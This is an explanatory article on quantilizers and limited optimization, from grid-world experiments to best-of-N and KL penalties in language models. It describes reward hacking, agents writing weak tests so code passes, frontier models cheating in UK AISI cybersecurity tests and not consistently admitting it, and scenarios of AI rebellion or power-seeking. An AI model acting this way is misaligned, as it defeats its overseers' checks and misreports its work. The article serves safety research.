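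Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. After a million steps, a standard learning agent averaged about 0.92 in observed reward and 0.03 or less in true reward. With four goal tiles, the quantilizing agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77 in true reward, depending on *δ*. With one goal tile, they averaged only 0.05 to 0.38. Results varied widely between runs, as expected of an agent that makes one random choice and sticks to it.

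This version requires only that honest ways of scoring well greatly outnumber corrupt ones, and does not rely on trusted human behaviour. That condition may hold in some familiar cases, such as a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that a quantilizer could give up that 20% and choose among many ways to win.

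In most tasks, however, an agent can't collect reward by staying in one place, so it must choose among policies, rules that specify what to do in each state. Sampling from all the high-scoring policies would not help if most of them led to the same shower, so the general version picks policies that draw their rewards from separate sets of states. Everitt and colleagues call this version impractical because it must first estimate the value of every policy.

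Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, found a version that a computer can solve efficiently. It applies to a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Let *Z*(*s*) be the share of time that a policy spends in state *s*, counting earlier steps more heavily if the designers discount the future, and let *Z*₀(*s*) be the share for a trusted reference policy. Kosoy's agent maximizes

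(expected reward) − *η* × (the largest value of *Z*(*s*)/*Z*₀(*s*)),

where *η* reflects how much the proxy overrates states under the reference policy. If the reference policy spends 1% of its time in a state and the new one spends 5%, the ratio for that state is 5. As in Taylor's game, the worst hidden penalty falls entirely where the ratio is largest.

This agent no longer samples from the top of a ranked list, but Kosoy proved that it keeps several convenient features of ordinary planning. With the usual form of discounting, the best policy needs to depend only on the present state. Linear programming, a standard optimization technique, finds this policy in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. Kosoy concluded that quantilizing is not qualitatively harder than maximizing.

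The result requires a known, finite model and a hidden penalty that adds up state by state, so it does not resolve Taylor's worry about share trades that spell out a dangerous program, where the harm lies in the whole sequence. Designers could make each state record every trade so far, but a million yes-or-no trades have 2^1,000,000 possible histories, and even an algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the size of the model would be far too slow to use.

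### Setting the degree of softness

In January 2023 Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, proposed using measured errors in the proxy to set how softly an agent optimizes. Taylor had already shown how to choose *q* from a limit on the average error. Gillen's proposal replaces the single proxy score with a probability distribution over what each policy's true utility might be. Designers test these predictions on ordinary cases held back from training to get a limit on their average error. The agent then considers every utility function within that limit and picks the mixture of policies with the best worst case, so it optimizes harder when the predictions are more accurate.

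The best mixture is often an ordinary quantilizer, but sometimes it leaves out the very top of the ranking. Taylor's limit on the average error gives no reason to distrust the top-ranked action more than the next, whereas the newer version can account for some estimates being less reliable than others. As a simplified example, suppose three equally common kinds of plan have estimated utilities of 50 ± 5, 80 ± 10 and 100 ± 60. Their worst cases are 45, 70 and 40, so a cautious agent does best with the second kind. Plans at the top of a ranking often resemble the third kind, because they are unusual and the designers have little data about them.

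The *AISC team report*, published in June 2023 by a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program, examines variations on the quantilizer, including one without randomness. Designers who knew exactly how the errors are distributed could have the agent always take the action at the best percentile. But small mistakes about the distribution can greatly change which percentile is best, which is a reason to keep the worst-case approach.

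Test data can't establish how reliable the predictions are in situations that never occur in the training data. A commenter raised the practical worry that it will always be tempting to let the agent optimize a little more, and that each step will look harmless until one turns out to be harmful. Gillen has since written that most of the posts from before mid-2023 do not represent Gillen's current views on how difficult alignment is.

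### Would a quantilizer stay a quantilizer?

Arbital and MIRI argue that a quantilizer need not share the satisficer's tendency to turn into a maximizer, since few actions in a sensible base distribution would build a maximizer. MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant reply that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own algorithm when it changes itself or builds other agents.

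These claims are compatible. If one ordinary action in a million hands control to a maximizer, the cost bound implies that a 1% quantilizer does so in at most one decision in 10,000, which supports Arbital and MIRI. But the quantilizer's rule doesn't penalize such an action, and a maximizing successor would probably earn a high proxy score, so the real rate may well be close to that limit. At the limit, the chance of at least one handover in 10,000 independent decisions is about 63%. The one-in-a-million figure would also vary by job, since people hardly ever build optimizers while painting a car but often do when designing software.

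Gillen agreed that quantilizers aren't always stable and suggested penalizing plans that gain much more power than one would expect of a quantilizer. A commenter replied that quantilizing agents can be stable, citing then-unpublished work.

Demski's recursive quantilization, first posted in July 2018, applies quantilization to the design of the agent itself. In one version, the designers start with simple question-answering systems. They ask one what a safe distribution over better systems would be, and another how to score those systems. They then quantilize to select a system for the next level, and repeat. The process is meant to settle on a system that would choose a system like itself. *Recursive Quantilizers II* lists requirements that the earlier model failed to meet. People should be able to correct how every part of the system reaches its answers, including any part that handles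 corrections.

### Is a quantilizer just a limited maximizer?

One critic called quantilizers a failure, arguing that they amount to maximizers with a limited output. The argument compares a quantilizer with *q* = 2⁻ⁿ to a perfect maximizer that must write its plan in *n* bits. If shorter plans are more probable in the base distribution, any *n*-bit plan has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. The quantilizer's choices then score about as well as the maximizer's best plan.

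Conversely, a maximizer with limited output can match a quantilizer. A fixed pseudo-random generator can produce a numbered list of plans. About one in 2ⁿ of them is in the top 2⁻ⁿ fraction, so one should appear within the first few times 2ⁿ entries, and the maximizer can identify it by giving its number, which takes about *n* bits. On this argument, a one-in-a-million quantilizer is as capable as a maximizer with 20 bits of output, give or take a constant number of bits. MIRI's researchers already doubted that limiting an AI's output would make it safe, so the critic saw no reason to trust quantilizers either.

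The argument assumes that plans can be computer programs and that the base distribution favours short ones. It also compares only proxy scores. A short program that creates a dangerous agent would be fairly common under such a distribution, but it is extremely rare in human behaviour, and a quantilizer based on human behaviour could raise its probability by a factor of at most 1/*q*. The objection therefore works against quantilizing over arbitrary programs. The cost bound still holds when the base distribution is safe, but the objection shows that a value of *q* means little without a safe base distribution.

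### Power-seeking without maximizing

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that some tendencies people associate with maximizers do not depend on maximizing. In their example, Pac-Man can die at once or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A maximizer survives in four of them. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 is certain to survive in two and has even odds in the other four, so it is never more likely to die than survive. A 50% quantilizer that starts with equal probabilities for the three outcomes is more likely to survive than die in four of the six.

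Survival is usually favoured because it leads to more outcomes. The general theorem compares two sets of options, where the larger contains *n* copies of the smaller. If any utility function's values are reassigned among the outcomes in every possible way, at least *n* times as many of the resulting versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Staying active and gaining resources usually keep more outcomes available, so under most versions the agent tends towards them. Turner concluded that the problem with such agents is more that a change of goal redirects them so easily than that they maximize too hard.

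The theorem covers a finite list of options, and the swaps that match the smaller set with its copies must leave the full list unchanged. It also counts all versions of a utility function equally, although designers don't pick goals at random. The most important limitation here is that, for quantilizers, it requires a uniform base distribution, which removes the feature meant to make them safe. If the base distribution comes from human behaviour, the cost bound still limits how often a quantilizer seizes power, whatever its utility function.

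### Aiming for a range

All of these agents still rank actions by a score and prefer those with the highest scores. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that instead tracks several quantities and tries to bring their expected totals inside a target set, called an aspiration. For a shopping trip, the aspiration might be ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

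The agent plans one step at a time. Before each action it works out which expected totals are still attainable, and afterwards it adjusts its target for the next state. Suppose it should gather 6 kilograms of apples in expectation and could gather anywhere from 0 to 10. It first picks an action by any rule its designers like. Say this action leaves expected totals from 8 to 10 attainable. Since these are all above 6, the agent also picks a second action, which leaves totals from 0 to 4 attainable. It then takes one of the two with equal probability, aiming for 8 kilograms after the first or 4 after the second, which averages 6.

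Dima and colleagues proved that this procedure meets any attainable target, given an accurate model of a finite world in which no state recurs. If the target is "at least this much" of a single quantity, the agent begins as a kind of satisficer. As it narrows its targets, it rules out the maximum more often than a satisficer would. It still has to calculate the maximizing and minimizing policies to know what is attainable.

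To track *d* quantities, the agent needs *d* + 1 reference policies whose results surround the target. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long it takes to find these policies. In their experiments on small random environments, the number of search rounds grew roughly in proportion to *d*, and they conjecture that this holds more widely. They had only preliminary results for agents that learn from experience instead of planning with a known model.

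The guarantee also covers only averages, so an agent that buys no fruit half the time and twenty pieces the other half meets a target of ten. And it covers only the quantities in the target, so an agent could meet a target of less than one euro per piece by stealing the fruit. Dima and colleagues propose using the remaining freedom in choosing actions to make the agent safer. It could prefer actions that make the total less variable, or avoid states from which a malfunction could cause disorder in its surroundings. They advise against simply minimizing any such measure, because that would bring back the problems of optimization, and suggest choosing at random while favouring safer actions. These criteria are heuristics, with no proof that they limit harm. One of them keeps the agent close, as measured by KL divergence, to a default policy, perhaps learned from people. Like a quantilizer,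 it therefore depends on finding a trusted distribution.

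## Limiting optimization in language models (2022 to 2026)

Large language models gave designers a practical base distribution, which they had lacked when Taylor proposed quantilizers. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a very large collection of mostly human text. It can then assign a probability to any answer, roughly according to how likely a person would be to write it, and developers can sample as many answers as they like. The usual proxy utility is a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score new ones.

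Developers use the score in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N answers and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the model to earn higher scores, and subtract from each score a penalty proportional to the model's KL divergence from the pretrained model. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) described all the leading language models of the time as agents trained in this second way. Both methods limit how far optimization moves a model from human writing, but only best-of-N gives the same protection as a quantilizer.

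### Best-of-N keeps the quantilizer's bound

Best-of-N can return an action *a* only if *a* is among the N draws, which has probability at most N × *p*(*a*). No action therefore becomes more than N times as likely as it is under *p*. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/N has the same cap, so its 1/*q* bound on expected cost also applies to best-of-N.

In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, best-of-100 picks the harmful top plan whenever it is sampled, which has probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.095. Its expected harm is therefore about 952, compared with 1,000 for a 1% quantilizer. Its average proxy score is also slightly lower, 990.6 instead of 995.5, because about 37% of the time none of the 100 draws is in the top 1%.

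Best-of-N also gains a lot of reward for a small departure from the base model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the highest reward that any method could reach at each level of KL divergence from the base model. On a safety task and a summarization task, best-of-N came close to this limit, while PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, fell well short.

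Like any quantilizer built by sampling, this method needs a lot of computing power, since ten bits of optimization take about a thousand draws for every answer. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a larger model would probably be a better use of that computing power. A commenter suggested training a second model on the selected answers, much as Carey did with the top-ranked demonstrations, so that developers run the search only once. But the second model only approximates the selected distribution, so the cap no longer holds exactly.

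### Why a KL limit gives no such bound

The KL divergence of a new distribution *Q* from the base distribution *p* is

Σ *Q*(*a*) × ln(*Q*(*a*)/*p*(*a*)).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The formula averages over actions, so a huge increase in the probability of one action adds little to the total if the agent still rarely takes it.

Suppose training raises the probability of a catastrophic action from 10⁻⁹ to 0.1 and scales down the probabilities of all other actions by the same factor. The KL divergence from the base distribution is 0.1 × ln(10⁸) + 0.9 × ln(0.9), or only about 1.75 nats, even though the catastrophic action is now 10⁸ times as likely. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence keeps about the top 17% of the base distribution and multiplies no action's probability by more than about 5.7, so the risk stays below six in a billion.

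A tight enough limit would still help. But to keep this action's probability to one in a thousand, designers would have to hold the total divergence to about 0.013 nats, which would leave very little room to improve anything else.

In practice, developers usually apply a penalty instead of a fixed limit. If *β* is the weight of the penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by *e*^(score/*β*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The one-in-a-billion action reaches a probability of 0.1 if it scores about 18.5 × *β* higher than the rest. The penalty is therefore safe only if the proxy never overrates a dangerous action by that much. Restricting scores to the range from 0 to 1 restores a limit, since no answer's probability can then increase by more than a factor of *e*^(1/*β*), but with *β* = 0.05 that factor is about 500 million.

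A useful property of KL divergence is that any finite limit on it rules out actions the base distribution never takes, because such actions make the divergence infinite. Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, another common measure, lacks this property and lets an agent put its whole allowance into the highest-scoring behaviour.

### When the base distribution is only an imitation

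A pretrained model only approximates human behaviour. If people never take some action but the model gives it a 1% chance, an agent that copies the model exactly has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from human behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues argue that we should expect this kind of gap, because a careful imitator can't rule out behaviour in situations it has never seen. They study an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the human data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One explanation is "people behave as they always have". Another is "people behave as they always have until event E, and then maximize reward". If E has never happened, both fit the data equally well. The second program is only a little longer, so the imitator still gives it significant weight.

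An agent can then wait for E and start maximizing. Its KL divergence from the imitator is roughly the number of extra bits in the longer program, no matter how long the agent continues afterwards or how safe the people were. The agent can therefore get near-maximal reward while keeping that divergence small. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues proved that their number falls extraordinarily slowly.

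No computer can run the ideal imitator, so the researchers looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy played a student, and a second copy, trained by reinforcement learning, played a teacher that earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive. They gave the teacher a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the scorer gave empty replies a neutral 0.5. The first few silences used much of the 20 nats, but later ones used little, because the pretrained model gives a high probability to continuing an established pattern. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less reliably. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the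 time.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the model imitating it. The experiment supports only part of the theory, because it did not test whether near-maximal reward generally comes from simple behaviour.

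Their remedy is an imitator that asks for help. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible explanation of human behaviour gives it. If three plausible explanations give an action probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0, the imitator uses 0. Its probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks a person what to do. As long as the true explanation stays among the plausible ones, the imitator is never more likely than a person to take a given action. A KL limit relative to the imitator is therefore at least as strict as one relative to people.

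This would reliably prevent things that people never do, but the arithmetic above would still apply to things they do once in a billion times. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues expect the method to allow decent superhuman performance, but not the best possible.

### How true reward changes with pressure

Most tests of these methods measure the quality of ordinary answers, not rare catastrophes. In a typical result, true reward rises at first as optimization pressure increases, then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing.

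Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They call the point where true reward peaks the "hacking threshold". Their main theorem covers best-of-N and several related methods, and treats true reward as a function of an answer's rank on the proxy. As optimization pressure increases, average true reward either rises steadily, falls steadily, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

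Because true reward has at most one turning point, designers who can measure it on a sample of answers can find the best setting with a simple numerical search. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to a single prompt, using a proxy that was wrong only about the top 5%. They also softened the selection to favour high scores without always taking the highest. With about 50 or more draws, this gave roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. In a second experiment, which used learned reward models, some proxies were misleading from the start, and for those the best setting was not to select at all.

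Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example small enough to check by hand.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The base model's average true reward is 0.31. As the KL penalty weakens, the average rises to a peak of about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 at the weakest penalty tested. Best-of-N peaks at 0.68 with eight draws. At 100 draws it falls to about 0.29, which is worse than a single draw, and with more draws it approaches 0.10 as the rare output *e* appears in nearly every sample.

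The shape depends on where the proxy is wrong. If the proxy were the true reward plus a constant, it would rank every output correctly, and more selection would never hurt. Wahi also tried a proxy that overrates *a*, the most common output, and both methods then did worse from the start. Staying close to the base model doesn't protect against this error, because the base model already produces *a* half the time.

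### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, proved a more general result about the benefits of moderate pressure. They first consider a very capable agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy for good outcomes. Under their assumptions, the agent avoids catastrophe only if the proxy contains an impractical amount of information about the true reward. The strongest assumption is that learning the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the others. Real reward models depend on generalization, so the result may be too pessimistic about them.

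The second result, Goldilocks' Law, concerns a limited agent. It starts with an equal chance of following each of the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designers' goals. It then maximizes *λ* × (expected proxy reward) minus the KL divergence from this starting distribution, where *λ* is the optimization pressure. However little information the designers can convey about the true reward, some proxy and some positive *λ* give a better average result than the starting policies.

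The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the starting policies differ in true value. When *λ* is very small, the gain is roughly *λ* times the covariance between proxy and true value across those policies, so any proxy that tends to rank the better ones higher helps at first. But the theorem proves only that a suitable proxy and *λ* exist, and it doesn't show how to find them. A proxy that ranks the starting policies in reverse order lowers true value at any small *λ*.

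### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Designers can instead keep N large and correct the score. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to ordinary answers. Its predictions tend to be worse for unusual answers, where the reward model is also less reliable. Their method subtracts the prediction error from the score and picks the answer with the highest corrected score. Like Gillen's proposal, it discounts high estimates that rest on little evidence.

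They tested it on a small language model with three sets of reasoning problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Score alone, best N | Score alone, N = 512 | Score with penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

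On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the damage from large N. Accuracy still slipped from a peak of 82.6%, so it did not improve steadily with N, contrary to what Yu and colleagues say in their text. On the two harder tests, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. These tests were demanding because the small network had trained only on GSM8K problems. The result suggests that much of the benefit comes from avoiding odd answers, such as those that ignore the required format, rather than from better use of the reward model.

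### Does limiting optimization cost too much?

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Google DeepMind judged that limiting optimization reduces performance too much to be a good mitigation. It also noted that researchers had not tested most such methods on frontier systems, and it called for more experiments on the trade-off.

The exception it named was a method from *MONA* (2025), which trains an agent one step at a time and rewards each step according to whether an overseer approves of it. A coding agent trained this way has no incentive to write weak tests so that its code will pass them later. *MONA* objects to the alternatives because distance from a safe policy may have little to do with risk, and because it is hard to say what counts as good enough with a quantilizer.

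There is evidence that limiting optimization can sacrifice a lot of performance. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a rule for stopping training before true reward can start to fall. The rule worked in every simulated case, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the attainable reward on average, depending on the environment. Carey's earlier quantilizers had clearly beaten plain imitation in only one of three tasks.

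But a limit doesn't reduce true performance if it stops the agent at the peak. In the best-of-N experiments, less optimization or a more cautious score gave better answers. The peak is hard to find, though. Khalaf and colleagues need a sample of true rewards to find it, and designers without one have to stop early to be safe. Yu and colleagues avoid this requirement, but so far only with a small model on problems that have checkable answers.

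DeepMind's judgement therefore seems right for tasks where the base model very rarely produces a good answer, such as finding a cure no one has thought of. It seems too sweeping for tasks the model already does well some of the time, where a few samples are enough to get a good answer and optimizing further mostly exploits errors in the score.

### Risk-averse AIs

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes changing an AI's preferences instead of how hard it optimizes. The AI would still maximize expected utility, but each extra dollar of resources would be worth less to it than the last. Its developers could then pay it a modest amount not to rebel if its goals turned out to conflict with theirs.

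The recommended utility function for wealth *w* is 1 − *e*^(−*αw*), which levels off at 1. Suppose *α* is 0.01 per dollar, and a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning almost unlimited resources and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. Rebelling then has an expected utility of 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it *x* dollars, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − *e*^(−0.01*x*)). A promise of $394 is enough to make cooperation the better choice, whereas a risk-neutral AI would want roughly half the universe. Spread over time at a 10% annual discount rate, $394 comes to about ten cents a day.

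The deal works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, so it fails for an AI that is nearly certain to win. An AI that is too risk-averse may prefer a near-certain theft of $10 to a larger but less certain wage.

The proposal makes rebellion less attractive to an AI but does not make the AI mild. Like the agent with the pink car, a risk-averse AI maximizes the expected value of a bounded function, and it may still go to great lengths to be a little more certain that it has finished a task. It could even use up the world's resources to do so, which one reader of Forethought's newsletter thought diminishing utility would prevent.

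When another reader brought up quantilizers, one of the proposal's authors called them a cool idea but said that training one is an open problem. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it needs no extra training, but it is harder to apply to an agent that must take thousands of steps. To keep the cost bound, the agent would have to select among whole sequences of steps, which means running the entire task N times.

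### Do more capable agents cheat more?

The UK's AI Security Institute measured how often leading models cheat in cybersecurity tests, in which models search for a hidden "flag" within set limits. It counted any shortcut that broke the rules or went outside the task as cheating. Every model it checked tried to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Differences that small could be due to chance. The institute found no link between capability and the tendency to cheat, CyberScoop reported, and attributed much of the variation to how developers train their models.

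These findings are compatible with Goodhart's law, which concerns how hard a faulty proxy is optimized, not how capable the model is. A developer can make a model more capable while also fixing the rewards that encouraged cheating. To isolate the effect of optimization pressure, researchers would have to train the same model to different degrees on the same faulty reward. The theory of Monteiro Paes and colleagues predicts that a weaker KL penalty would lead to more reward hacking in such an experiment.

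Even if the rate of cheating stays constant, cheating could become more dangerous, because more capable models may find more effective ways to do it. Asking models about their cheating is an unreliable check. In AISI's tests, they did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.
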